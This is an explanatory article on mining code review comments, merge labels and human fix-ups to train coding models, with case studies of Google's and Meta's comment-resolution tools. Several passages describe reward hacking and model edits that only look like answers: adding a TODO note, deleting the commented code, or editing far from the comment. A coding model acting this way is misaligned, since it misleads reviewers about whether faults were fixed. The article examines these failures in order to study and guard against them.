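# Code review comments and human corrections as training signals for coding models

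## What a code review records and what a merge label leaves out

In code review, a second person reads a proposed change to a program before the change joins the project's main code. Many projects do this on GitHub, a website that stores code and its history. A programmer opens a *pull request*, a proposed change with a title and a description, and other people read it, comment on it, and accept or reject it. Google's engineers call roughly the same thing a "changelist", and Meta's call it a "diff". A project's *maintainers* are the people with authority to accept changes.

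Many pull requests now come from *coding agents*, language models that read a repository (a project's files and their history), run tools and write code with little step-by-step direction. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five such agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. GitHub also records what people did with these pull requests.

That record interests people who train coding models because reviewers produce it as part of their normal work, so nobody has to pay for it separately. The simplest way to use it is to keep only the *merge label*, which records whether a maintainer merged a pull request into the main code. The written comments, replies and later code changes are harder to use, and it is not obvious in advance how much they would help.

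### From submission to merge

Take an invented online shop whose maintainer asks an agent for a function that returns a product's mean star rating. The agent opens a pull request with a two-line *patch*, the set of lines a change adds and removes:

```python
def mean_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

GitHub now holds the description, the patch, and the *commit* that contains the patch (a saved step in the code's history, with an author and a time). A reviewer reads the patch and writes two *review comments*. One comment, on the second line, is "This crashes if a product has no ratings yet." The function divides by zero when the list is empty. The other, on the first line, is "Please call this average_rating."

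GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments* lists what the platform stores for each comment: the text, the file and line, the surrounding part of the patch, the author, the author's standing in the project, and when the comment was written and edited. The platform also stores the commit on which the reviewer first commented, so a researcher can later reconstruct what the reviewer saw. Each reply links to the comment it answers. The reviewer then submits the whole review under one of the three decisions in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: comment, approve or, as our reviewer does, request changes.

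*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the author of a change at Google usually responds to a review comment. The author edits the code, replies "Done.", marks the comment as resolved and sends a new snapshot. If the reviewer is satisfied, they reply "LGTM", for "looks good to me"; otherwise another round begins. Authors may also argue that a comment does not apply. They abandon some changelists, either because the review showed that the change was a bad idea or because they have replaced it with smaller ones.

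A *resolved thread* on GitHub is a comment and its replies that someone has marked as dealt with. The mark is weaker evidence that someone acted on the comment than the word "resolved" suggests. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, the person who opened the pull request and anyone with write access to the repository can resolve a thread. GitHub records who resolved it but not why. A project can also require every thread to be resolved before a merge, which gives a person in a hurry a reason to resolve a thread that nobody acted on.

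In the shop, the maintainer does the work herself. She adds a *fix-up commit*, a change made after the first submission and before the merge:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return None
    return round(sum(ratings) / len(ratings), 1)
```

She then resolves both threads, the reviewer approves, and she merges. No comment mentions rounding to one decimal place, which the shop's designer had asked for in person that morning.

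GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) explains that a reviewer can write "@copilot Address this comment" to have GitHub's agent, Copilot, change the code and push the result. A later commit on an agent's pull request may therefore not be a human correction, so anyone who assembles training data has to check who wrote it.

The merge method also determines which commits reach the main branch. A plain merge keeps every commit, but a "squash", as GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains, combines them into one. After a squash, a researcher who mined only the main branch would find a sound four-line function but not the agent's faulty one.

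### Notation, and everything the example could teach

Let *x* be the request together with the repository as it stood when the agent began. The agent's patch is *y*, a review comment is *c*, the merged version is *y′*, and the merge label *m* is 1 if a maintainer merged the pull request and 0 if not. When maintainers reject a pull request, there is no *y′*, so what a model learns from merged versions comes only from patches that somebody thought worth keeping.

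The shop's small pull request yields a surprising number of possible signals.

| Record | In the example | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 1 | Reward the patch, or keep it as a good example |
| Review decisions | Changes requested, then approval | Grade each version separately |
| Text of *c* | The crash; the name | Teach a model to write such comments, or to avoid what they criticise |
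| Position of *c* | Line 2; line 1 | Locate the fault |
| *y*, *c* and *y′* together | Crash remark, then a check for an empty list | Teach a model to carry out a comment |
| *y′* alone | The four-line function | Example answer to *x* |
| *y′* beside *y* | Merged version beside submitted one | Mark one answer as better than the other |
| Edit without a comment | Rounding | Example of a wish that nobody wrote down |
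| Code left alone | The division itself | Weak sign of approval |
| Replies and resolved threads | Two threads resolved | Estimate which comments were worth making |
| Effort | One extra commit, and the time it took | Estimate what the agent's mistakes cost |

Some platforms also record unfinished work or ratings. Frömmgen and colleagues report that Google's editing system keeps a snapshot at every file save, including automatic saves that typically happen every 30 seconds, so it has the intermediate attempts as well as the versions sent for review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Copilot's pull requests, which collect a rating separate from the merge decision, with an optional reason after a thumbs-down.

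### Three ways to train on it

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further to reproduce example outputs. The trainer would show the model *x* and adjust its internal numbers to make *y′* a more probable answer, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such demonstrations are rich in information but that collecting them from people does not scale. Code review produces them as a by-product. However, the model imitates all of *y′*, including the rounding, which nothing in *x* required.

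A *preference pair* consists of two outputs for the same request, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. The obvious pair marks the corrected function *y′* as better than the model's original *y*, which usefully shows the model its own mistake next to a repair. But the mark applies to the whole function, so the pair doesn't show that the check for an empty list, not the new name, prevents a crash.

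Reinforcement learning does not need a reference answer. The model writes its own patches, each patch is given a numerical reward, and training makes patches with high rewards more likely. The merge label could supply the reward for *y*, but patches that no maintainer has seen have no label, so the trainer must either keep people reviewing or build a second model that predicts their verdicts. Both options allow *reward hacking*, in which the model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For instance, a model rewarded for merges might learn to submit trivial changes that maintainers have little reason to reject.

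### How few bits there are in a merge

Information theory has a measure for how much an outcome can tell anyone on average. This is its *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a fraction *p* of pull requests get merged, the entropy of the label is

H(*m*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Take *p* = 0.838, the rate that Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found for 567 pull requests written with the agent Claude Code. A merge was the likely outcome and so yields only 0.25 bits. A refusal yields 2.63 bits but happens about one time in six. Weighted by how often each occurs, that is 0.214 + 0.425, or about 0.64 bits per pull request. All 567 labels together come to some 362 bits, which is about 45 bytes. The reviewer's remark about the crash is 45 characters long. (English compresses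 well, so the remark holds fewer bits than its length in bytes suggests, but the comparison gives the scale.)

Even 0.64 is an upper limit, because someone who has already read *x* and *y* can often guess the verdict, and the label adds only what they couldn't predict. Some of that added information has little to do with the patch, because two maintainers may decide differently about the same code, and GitHub marks a pull request as merged if its commits reach the main branch by another route, even if it never met the project's review rules.

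The label also contains no line number and no reason. If the shop's maintainer had closed the pull request without merging it, *m* would be 0 whether the cause was a crash, a disliked name or a cancelled feature. A label of *m* = 1 can also mislead, because the maintainer accepted the revised patch *y′*, not the agent's original patch *y*. Training on a dataset that attaches the label to *y* would reward a function that fails on every new product.

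The AI company Thinking Machines makes the general version of this argument in *LoRA Without Regret*. Supervised training arguably supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens in the example, whereas the common form of reward-based training supplies a roughly constant amount per attempt, regardless of length. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, supervised training supplies around a thousand times more information per token. In the company's mathematics experiment, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits, at one bit per attempt. A computer can easily check that many mathematical answers, but merge labels for the same number of attempts would require 320,000 human decisions.

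Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning from one-bit rewards works very well at scale, but they object that it is slow when the model can hardly ever solve the task. A few bits about what the model should learn can be more useful than many bits about something else, so the case for using the whole review record needs some care.

### Why more text is not automatically more usable

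Theory suggests that review comments could be much more useful for training than merge labels. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a hidden chain of *L* reasoning steps, with |S| options at each step. If the learner is told only whether the entire chain is right, the difficulty grows as |S|^L, since it may have to try every combination. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can settle one step at a time, and the difficulty grows as |S| × *L*. If it is also given the correction for that mistake, the difficulty grows as *L*. A full demonstration reduces the difficulty to a constant. With ten options and five steps, the first three expressions equal 100,000, 50 and 5.

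The merge label, the position of a comment, a suggested fix and the merged version match that scale only loosely. A reviewer may leave the first mistake, or later ones, unmarked, and a request for code usually has many acceptable answers, while the puzzle has only one. The guarantees also assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased. In the same analysis, the problem is infinitely hard if the feedback is random text.

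*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the condition about interpretation. It starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. In the classical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot decrypt them learns nothing. The paper therefore defines usable information as how much a text improves the predictions of a learner with limited computing power. Under this definition, processing such as decryption can create information, which classical theory rules out.

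Many review comments can't be understood out of context. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 per cent named existing code outside the change. One comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file that the pull request did not touch. A training example containing only the patch and the comment would give a model the function's name but no way to know what it referred to. Adding the file would make the comment useful. Other comments depend on a conversation or an old decision that no file contains, and counting comments that name outside code misses those.

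The form of a comment can also mislead, because a question may really be a request. Frömmgen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who asks whether a field can ever become null. The developer is expected to find out and, if it can, add a check. A model trained only to answer the question would leave out the check.

Song and colleagues show that a model may learn to ignore even clear feedback if training simply rewards its attempts before and after receiving it, because the objective would still be well-defined if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback. In their experiments, this approach improved second attempts but barely improved first ones. The first attempt matters most for a coding agent, since the aim is a patch that needs no comment.

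Many pull requests also have no review comments to learn from. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found them on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22 per cent. A lack of comments might mean that the code was good, that the reviewer barely looked, or that the discussion took place in a chat room. Every closed pull request does have a merge label, though it is a poor signal.

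### Corrections, scope changes and taste edits

The merged version *y′* is code, so it needs no interpreting, but the difference between *y* and *y′* mixes together edits made for different reasons. The shop's fix-up commit, for example, contains three kinds of edit.

The check for an empty list is a *correction*, a human edit that fixes something that was wrong under the original request. A function for the mean rating must handle a product with no ratings, whether or not the request mentioned it. Rounding is a *scope change*, an edit made because the request changed. The agent could not have known what the designer would ask for, and a model trained on this edit as a correction would start rounding numbers without being asked. Replacing `mean_rating` with `average_rating` is a *taste edit*, which swaps one acceptable form for another that the editor prefers.

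The boundaries depend on *x*, which is often incomplete. If the shop had a written rule that the names of such functions begin with "average", the renaming would be a correction. The rounding would also be a correction if the original request had included the designer's wish. Even the correction is partly a matter of taste, since returning 0 for an unrated product would also have stopped the crash, and some shops might want that. GitHub's help page suggests opening a separate issue when a comment falls outside a pull request's scope, which would keep some scope changes out of *y′*, but a maintainer who can add the rounding in ten seconds will probably just add it.

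A company that wants a model to write in its house style may value edits that reflect a reviewer's taste more than anything else in the record. For a model that thousands of projects will use, though, the same edits are one person's habits presented as improvements.

Training on part of this record raises two questions. The first is what the signal adds to the merge label, given what the model can extract from it. The second is what bias the signal carries from which patches people chose to comment on or repair, and from their reasons for doing so.

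## Google's model for resolving review comments

The first large industrial use of these records was a tool that Google gave its engineers in 2023. When a reviewer commented on a changelist, a model proposed a code edit to address the comment, and the changelist's author could apply it with a click. Frömmgen and colleagues built the tool to save authors time. Authors at Google spend about 60 minutes actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it, and the time they need to address comments grows almost linearly with the number of comments.

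The model read and produced text but could not run tests, and today's coding agents can do far more. The choices behind its training data are still instructive, because anyone who trains on code reviews has to decide which reviews to trust.

### From a comment to a training example

The model came out of DIDACT, a method that Google developed for training on the process of writing software as well as on finished code. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes its common format, in which each example has a state (a code file), an intent (such as a review comment or a compiler error) and an action (what the developer did in response). The actions are written in DevScript, a compact language that lets a model rename a variable in dozens of places with a single action.

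For a review comment, Frömmgen and colleagues insert the reviewer's words into the file, disguised as an ordinary code comment, at the first line the reviewer marked. A line at the top names the task. The rating function from the online shop would look roughly like this:

```python
# Task: Please fix the code-review comments.
def mean_rating(ratings):
    # This crashes if a product has no ratings yet.
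    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The target is the author's edit, written as lines to add and remove:

```diff
 def mean_rating(ratings):
+    if not ratings:
+        return None
     return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

If the file is too long for the model, the lines farthest from the comment are cut first. This is sensible when the comment is about the line below it, but it can remove code the model needs when the comment depends on a function at the other end of the file.

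The same format works for other tasks, since a compiler error can replace the reviewer's comment. Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* explains that those examples come from Google's build logs and its snapshots of saved files, which together show how a developer fixed each error. The whole DIDACT corpus held over 3 billion examples, of which about 60 million, or 2 per cent, came from code review. The code review examples included comments from automated tools and comments on whole files. Frömmgen and colleagues then improved the model by training it further on comment resolution alone, using only comments that people had attached to particular lines.

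### How confident the model had to be

The model gave a probability with each edit, and the tool showed only edits above a threshold. Two measures describe the effect of moving that threshold:

precision = correct edits ÷ edits above the threshold

recall = correct edits ÷ all comments in the test set

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments. With a strict threshold, the model might offer 200 edits, of which 140 are correct, for a precision of 70 per cent and a recall of 14 per cent. With a looser threshold, it might offer 400 edits, of which 200 are correct, lowering precision to 50 per cent and raising recall to 20 per cent. Developers would see 60 more correct edits and 140 more incorrect ones.

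Google first aimed for a precision of 70 per cent. Early users found this too cautious, and when the team lowered the target to 50 per cent, users accepted suggestions at the same rate as before. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) write in *Resolving code review comments with ML* that the team went no lower at that stage because wrong edits take up developers' time and reduce their trust in the tool.

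An edit counted as correct only if it matched the human author's edit exactly. If the model's code had returned 0 for an unrated product where the author's returned `None`, a workable repair would have counted as wrong. Frömmgen and colleagues sometimes found the model's edit better than the human author's. Developers may therefore have found more than half of the suggestions acceptable.

They also report a recall of over 66 per cent at the 50 per cent precision target, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions. If the model offers at most one edit per comment, recall cannot exceed precision. Either the edits were right more often than the target required, or the team calculated recall differently.

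### What the "Done." filter keeps

A code author at Google can answer a review comment with "Done." by clicking a button. When Frömmgen and colleagues kept only the training examples in which the author had accepted the comment immediately and the only reply was "Done.", recall rose by more than 20 per cent. For comparison, doubling the model's size raised recall by 25 per cent, and increasing it further did not help.

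The result is somewhat uncertain because the team was building a product and did not run a controlled comparison of every change. The team also does not report whether it applied the same filter to the test set. If it did, part of the gain may come from training on the kind of comment that the test contained.

Still, there is a plausible reason for the filter to work. After a long discussion, the final edit may answer the fourth message in the thread, and a model that sees only the first has no way to predict it. An immediate "Done." makes it likely that the comment alone was enough to determine the edit. Another attempt at cleaning the data did not have this effect: when the team trained only on examples with a single comment, the model did not improve. (Meta's engineers later fine-tuned their own models on 64,000 pairs of comments and patches, as Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025),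 in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe.)

The filter also removes most of the ways an author can disagree. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) categorizes developers' replies to AI agents' review comments. Some developers wrote "Done", "Fixed" or "Made the change". Others considered the suggestion unnecessary, promised a fix in a later pull request, or passed the task back to an agent. One pointed out that the code four lines above already handled the problem. The study shows what kinds of reply the filter would discard, but not how often each occurs at Google, because people may well argue more with an AI reviewer than with a colleague.

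The selection can be written down. Let *e* be the author's response to comment *c* on patch *y*, where "no edit" is one possible response, and let *d* be 1 if the author replies at once with "Done." and 0 otherwise. Then

p(*e* | *y*, *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *y*, *c*) · p(*e* | *y*, *c*, *d* = 1) + P(*d* = 0 | *y*, *c*) · p(*e* | *y*, *c*, *d* = 0).

Fine-tuning on the filtered examples teaches the model only p(*e* | *y*, *c*, *d* = 1). When a new comment arrives, nobody knows *d* yet, so the model responds to every comment as if the author were about to agree with it. Asked whether a field can ever become null, it will tend to add a check. It has not learned from the authors who looked, found that the field could not be null, and left the code alone. (The larger pre-training set was less selective, so the model may have met some contested comments there.)

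This kind of gap mattered for Smart Paste, another Google tool, which adapts newly pasted code to its surroundings. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first model, trained only on pastes that developers went on to edit, suggested changes too often and that users accepted few of them. In the logs, 28 per cent of pastes had no edit nearby afterwards, and adding these as examples of when to do nothing was essential to fixing the problem. Later versions no longer needed a probability threshold, whereas the comment-resolution model depended on a threshold, extra filters and people to hold back unwanted edits.

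The bias is tolerable in a tool that only makes suggestions, because an author who disagrees with the reviewer can ignore the suggested edit and argue. A coding agent that handles reviews without supervision would need to know when to object or ask a question, which it can't learn from "Done." examples.

The filter also does not separate corrections from taste edits, since an author can reply "Done." to a suggested function name as readily as to a reported crash. It does not guarantee that the edit contains only the requested change, either. If the shop's maintainer had replied "Done." to the comment about the crash, her commit would still have included the rounding. The author also writes "Done." before the reviewer has looked at the new version, so the fix may be incomplete. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function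 that should reject any quantity of zero or less. The reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still allows zero. An author could write "Done." in good faith after making that partial fix.

### From comments to applied edits

Google measured the tool by the share of reviewers' comments that authors resolved by applying a suggested edit. It released two versions to a large number of engineers, starting with V1, which went to half of them for three months. V2 later replaced V1 for everyone. It also showed the suggestion to the reviewer, who could reject it before the author saw it.

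| Stage, as a share of comments | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments the tool considered | 100% | 100% |
| Model confident enough to suggest an edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| Reviewer let the suggestion through | no such step | about 31% |
| Author opened the suggestion | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applied it | 4.9% | 7.5% |

(For the reviewer's step, Frömmgen and colleagues print 33.1 per cent. Their percentages for this step and the next both imply about 31, so the printed figure is probably a slip.)

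In V1, the largest loss came after the model made its suggestion, because authors opened fewer than a third of the suggestions they received. Some disputed the comment instead, and others may have thought the fix too easy to need help. Authors applied 45.6 per cent of the suggestions they opened.

In V2 the model made suggestions for about half of all comments, partly because the team had lowered the target precision again, to 40 per cent, now that reviewers could catch mistakes. Reviewers let 63.6 per cent of the suggestions through, but this figure includes suggestions on which they took no action. The author still received those suggestions with a note that they had been "Reviewed", so the note is not reliable evidence that a reviewer had evaluated them.

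In V2, authors applied 69.5 per cent of the suggested edits they opened, compared with 45.6 per cent in V1. The edits had probably improved, since reviewers had removed some bad ones, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. V2 showed authors a small preview of the edit without a click, so those who opened the full version were already interested. Almost all the opened edits that authors did not apply had to be merged by hand with newer changes to the code.

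The 7.5 per cent figure is also favourable, since it is the top of the weekly range after V2 reached all engineers. The low was 5.4 per cent. The rate had reached 9.4 per cent during the trial with a smaller group. The base excludes comments that the tool ignored, such as those from automated tools, those not attached to a line, and those for which the reviewer had already written out an edit. Even so, reviewers at Google write tens of millions of comments a year, so a few per cent is a lot of edits. The team expects the tool to save hundreds of thousands of hours annually, but does not report measured savings.

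### What users' reactions could teach

Once the tool was running, it also produced records of how developers responded to the model's suggestions. When a developer changed a suggested edit before using it, Frömmgen and colleagues added the comment and the developer's version to the training data. These rewrites were the most useful responses for training, since they show the model what it should have written in a case it got partly wrong. They are probably not typical cases, because a developer is unlikely to rewrite a suggestion that is hopeless or already good enough. The team does not report how much these examples helped.

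A suggestion that the author opened but didn't apply may still have been a good one. The team considered such cases for a hand-picked test set of about 100 examples and found them "very noisy". It doesn't report trying them as training data. The V2 figures suggest one reason for the noise, since a good edit could go unused because the author had changed the same lines in the meantime. An author may also read a suggestion, understand the problem, and type a slightly different fix.

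The interface also had a large effect on acceptance. At first, the tool waited 1.5 seconds after a reviewer began typing before it requested an edit from the model, and many reviewers had moved on by the time the edit appeared. When the team cut the delay to half a second and made the model respond faster, authors accepted 18 per cent more of the suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues found that keeping each Smart Paste suggestion on the screen for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4 per cent. A model trained to avoid every suggestion that users ignored would therefore learn partly from when and how long suggestions appeared, not only from the quality of the edits.

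The team had hoped to improve the model using clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but most people who applied an edit did not click thumbs up. A thumbs-down was ambiguous, because some users meant that the edit was bad and others meant that the reviewer's comment was. Bug reports were rarer but much more informative, because each one automatically included the code, the comment and the wrong edit, and the user could add an explanation. The team added several of these reports to its hand-picked test set.

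### Edits that only look like answers

The thumbs-down clicks did help Frömmgen and colleagues find three recurring failures when they read the edits that trial users had disliked, along with a sample of others. They filtered these failures out of the model's output, so its training still did not prevent them.

In the first failure, the model responded to a comment by adding a note to fix the problem later. Asked to handle products that have no ratings, for example, it might add the line `# TODO: handle products with no ratings` without fixing the crash. A program that checked only whether the code near the comment had changed would count the comment as resolved. The model may have learned this from people. One developer in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* promised to address a comment in a follow-up pull request, which can be reasonable if the developer keeps the promise.

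The second problem was that the model sometimes deleted the block of code that the reviewer had commented on. Deleting all of `mean_rating`, for example, would prevent the crash on an empty list and remove the line that the reviewer complained about, as many good repairs also do. Reviewers sometimes do want code deleted, but the team blocked every edit that consisted only of deletions because it thought users' trust was worth more than the few correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues likewise stopped Smart Paste from deleting everything that a user had just pasted.

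The third was an edit in the wrong place, far from the comment. Any measure based only on whether the file changed after the review would count such an edit as a response. Blocking edits more than five lines away from the comment reduced thumbs-down clicks from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent of the edits that users opened. This filter must have blocked some good edits too, since a problem in a function is sometimes best fixed in the code that calls it.

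Reinforcement learning with a careless reward would encourage all three. Alenezi tested one such measure, which treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed, on artificial histories of small Python programs where it was known whether each problem had been fixed. The measure counted the problem as resolved in 72.9 per cent of the cases where it was still there. That figure depends on how Alenezi built the histories and does not estimate how often the measure would be wrong in real projects. But it shows that a changed line is weak evidence of a repair, which casts doubt on any resolution rate based on changed lines.

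Google's own measure is more reliable, because a person had to look at the edit and choose to apply it. But Alenezi, who cites the 7.5 per cent figure, points out that applying an edit doesn't necessarily repair the fault. An author in a hurry can apply a bad edit, and a later change can bring back a fault that a good edit removed.

### Reviewers who wrote for the model

V2 changed how reviewers wrote comments, as well as the responses to them. The suggestion appeared while the reviewer was typing, so the reviewer could see what edit the model produced from the comment so far. Frömmgen and colleagues observed that reviewers did some "prompt engineering", rewording their comments until the model produced the edit they wanted. In one case, the intended change appeared after a reviewer had typed little more than "I believe the recommended way". Others used the tool to recall the name of a library.

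This arrangement addressed a complaint from reviewers that, in V1, a model interpreted their words to the author before they could see the result. They objected partly because new engineers at Google learn the local conventions from reviews. A reworded comment is also likely to be clearer to human readers.

As training data, though, these comments differ from the ones the first model learned from. The reviewer has adjusted the wording to suit the model and may have stopped as soon as the right edit appeared, leaving a comment too short for anyone who cannot see the edit. The model also wrote the edit. If an author applies it and replies "Done.", the pair passes the filter, and the next model would learn to repeat the old model's edits. If no wording got the right edit, the comment would be less likely to produce such a pair, so the new examples would favour problems the old model could already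 solve. Frömmgen and colleagues do not report that this happened, and their test data came from reviews written without the tool. A company that keeps collecting such pairs would need to record which edits came from a model.

### What Google has published since

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported in June 2024 that code authors were addressing over 8 per cent of review comments with AI help. Google's later publications deal more with other features. For example, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) covers code completion and edits that developers request in ordinary language.

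Comment and edit pairs are now also part of the training data for a much larger model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that the company trained further on about a trillion tokens from its internal work. The corpus contains examples in nearly the same form as before: the code at the time of the comment, the comment, and the code after the author addressed it. In the paper's illustrative sample mixture, the broader category of code changes makes up 20 per cent.

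A later stage of the model's training uses logs from a feature that edits code on request, including whether the developer accepted, rejected or rewrote each result. People check these examples before the model trains on them.

In September 2025, Google compared the customised model with ordinary Gemini in a blind trial with 29,000 developers. Developers needed 23 per cent fewer rounds of conversation with the customised model, and the code they accepted from it was 16.8 per cent more likely to survive into their final submission. The trial tested the effect of training on the whole corpus of Google's own records, so it can't show how much the review comments contributed. Kini and colleagues credit examples of criticism and revision for a 13 per cent improvement on one public test of code editing, but the same model did 6 per cent worse on a version of that test that required a different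 edit format. They publish no comparison with a model trained without the review data.

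## Meta's selection of comment and patch pairs

Maddila and colleagues built Metamate for Code Review (MetaMateCR), which, like Google's tool, proposes a patch when a reviewer comments on a diff. Meta's engineers write tens of thousands of review comments a week, so the team had plenty of raw material, but it was hard to decide which patches answered which comments. Google treated an immediate "Done." as a convenient sign that an edit had answered a comment, whereas Meta paid people to read the comments and edits and judge them.

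### Why a mined pair is not yet an example

A mined pair consists of a reviewer's comment and the patch the author pushed afterwards, which may not address the comment. For example, a reviewer may write "I didn't know `sum` could do that," which calls for no change, and the author may then push a new version for other reasons. A model trained on that pair would learn to edit code in response to comments that don't request a change. A vague comment such as "This looks off" may lead to an excellent fix, but perhaps only because the author asked what the reviewer meant.

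Authors also often answer several comments in one patch, as the online shop's maintainer did when she fixed the crash and renamed the function. *Automating Code Review* (2025), a literature survey, warns that the revised code may contain changes that no reviewer requested, such as the rounding in the shop example.

Meta's annotators therefore checked whether the comment required a code change, whether it made clear what the reviewer expected, and whether the patch accurately addressed it. They also had to isolate the part of the patch that addressed the comment. In the shop's commit, they would keep the check for an empty list and discard the rest. This step removes scope changes such as the rounding, which Google's filter would have let through.

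Like Google's filter, Meta's criteria let through edits that are matters of taste, because no criterion checks whether the reviewer was right. They also exclude cases where an author rightly refused a request.

### From 5,000 pairs to 64,000

The team drew a random sample of pairs and excluded diffs that had failed a build, a test or a *lint* check (an automatic search for likely errors and breaches of style). That left 5,000 pairs. Two experts read each one and judged 2,900, or 58 per cent, fit for training. The team used these to fine-tune a version of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They called the result SmallLSFT.

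Contract workers with coding experience then expanded the collection to 18,000 pairs. An average of seven people worked on this for 14 weeks, which comes to about 30 new pairs per person per working day.

To go faster, the team fine-tuned a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify pairs as good or bad. They trained it on 7,500 of the human-labelled pairs and tested it on 700 others. Of the pairs it classified as good, 88 per cent were good (precision), and it found 75 per cent of the good pairs (recall). In less than a day, it added 46,000 pairs to the collection. The team trained a second 70-billion-parameter model, LargeLSFT, on all 64,000 pairs.

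If the classifier was as precise on the new pairs as on the test, 12 per cent of the 46,000, or about 5,500, were bad by the annotators' standards. This assumes that all 46,000 were pairs the classifier had accepted, and that the new material contained about the same share of good pairs as the test sample. That share can be worked out from the classifier's overall accuracy of 79 per cent. If *g* is the share of good pairs, the classifier's two kinds of error, good pairs missed and bad pairs accepted, must add up to 21 per cent:

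0.25*g* + 0.75*g* × (0.12 ÷ 0.88) = 0.21, so *g* ≈ 0.60.

This is close to the 58 per cent that the experts kept, so the estimate is reasonable if the new pairs came from the same kind of reviews. If only 40 per cent of the new pairs had been good, the same classifier would have accepted about 10,700 bad ones.

The human-labelled pairs may be a bigger problem. About 40 per cent of the test sample, drawn at random from these 18,000 pairs, was bad, yet the total of 64,000 includes all 18,000. Maddila and colleagues do not say whether they removed the pairs that people had rejected. If they didn't, the dataset would contain about 7,000 more bad pairs.

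The classifier also rejected one good pair in four. Meta could do without them because it had many more reviews to draw on, but the loss would matter if the classifier tended to reject a particular kind of pair, such as those with long patches. The annotators could trim a patch, but the classifier only sorted pairs into good and bad. The team describes no automatic trimming, so Meta would have had to include all of a commit like the shop's or leave it out.

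Maddila and colleagues accept some loss of quality because they think a large enough dataset can make up for it. Human labels at least gave the classifier a definite standard to learn. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) tried filtering review data with a language model and concluded that the task isn't trivial and needs explicit criteria for a valid example.

### Exact matches and applied patches

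The team compared its two models with GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, without fine-tuning it or giving it worked examples. GPT-4o was among the best models at coding when the work began in 2024, but newer models have long since overtaken it. The offline test, like Google's, counted only exact matches with the human author's version.

| Model | Review pairs used in training | Exact match offline | Applied, as a share of comments judged to need a change | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
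|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 59.22% | 10.53% | 21.27% |
| SmallLSFT | 2,900 | 63.11% | 16.13% | 27.55% |
| LargeLSFT | 64,000 | 67.96% | 19.75% | 28.74% |

The offline test had only 206 items, and the three scores correspond to 122, 130 and 140 exact matches. Each score therefore has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, and chance could explain much of the difference between models with adjacent scores. LargeLSFT also had a much larger context window than SmallLSFT (128,000 tokens against 16,000), so the extra pairs may not fully explain its higher score.

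The production figures come from many more comments. GPT-4o first classified each comment by whether it called for a code change. The tool then showed the author a patch if it passed the build, lint checks and tests, or if the reviewer had approved it. A patch counted as applied if the author clicked to accept it. Because many developers preferred to copy patches by hand, a patch also counted if the same code appeared on the same lines of the final version. The count missed copies that developers had moved or reworked, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Meta's rates are not comparable with Google's 7.5 per cent, which is a share of a broader set of comments.

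The paper gives LargeLSFT's production gain over GPT-4o as 6.6 percentage points in the introduction, but 9.2 in the abstract and the results. The results support the larger figure, since 19.75 − 10.53 = 9.22. The smaller figure roughly fits the introduction's statement that authors accepted 13 per cent of GPT-4o's patches, but that rate does not appear in the results. They give GPT-4o's rate as 10.71 per cent in one trial and 10.53 in the next.

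Even the 9.2-point gain doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Meta gave each of its own models to all engineers as soon as it was ready, so SmallLSFT ran from 18 December 2024 to 14 January 2025 and LargeLSFT ran in February. Engineers may write different kinds of code over the holidays. But GPT-4o's rate barely changed between its two trials in successive months, so timing is less likely to explain the whole gain.

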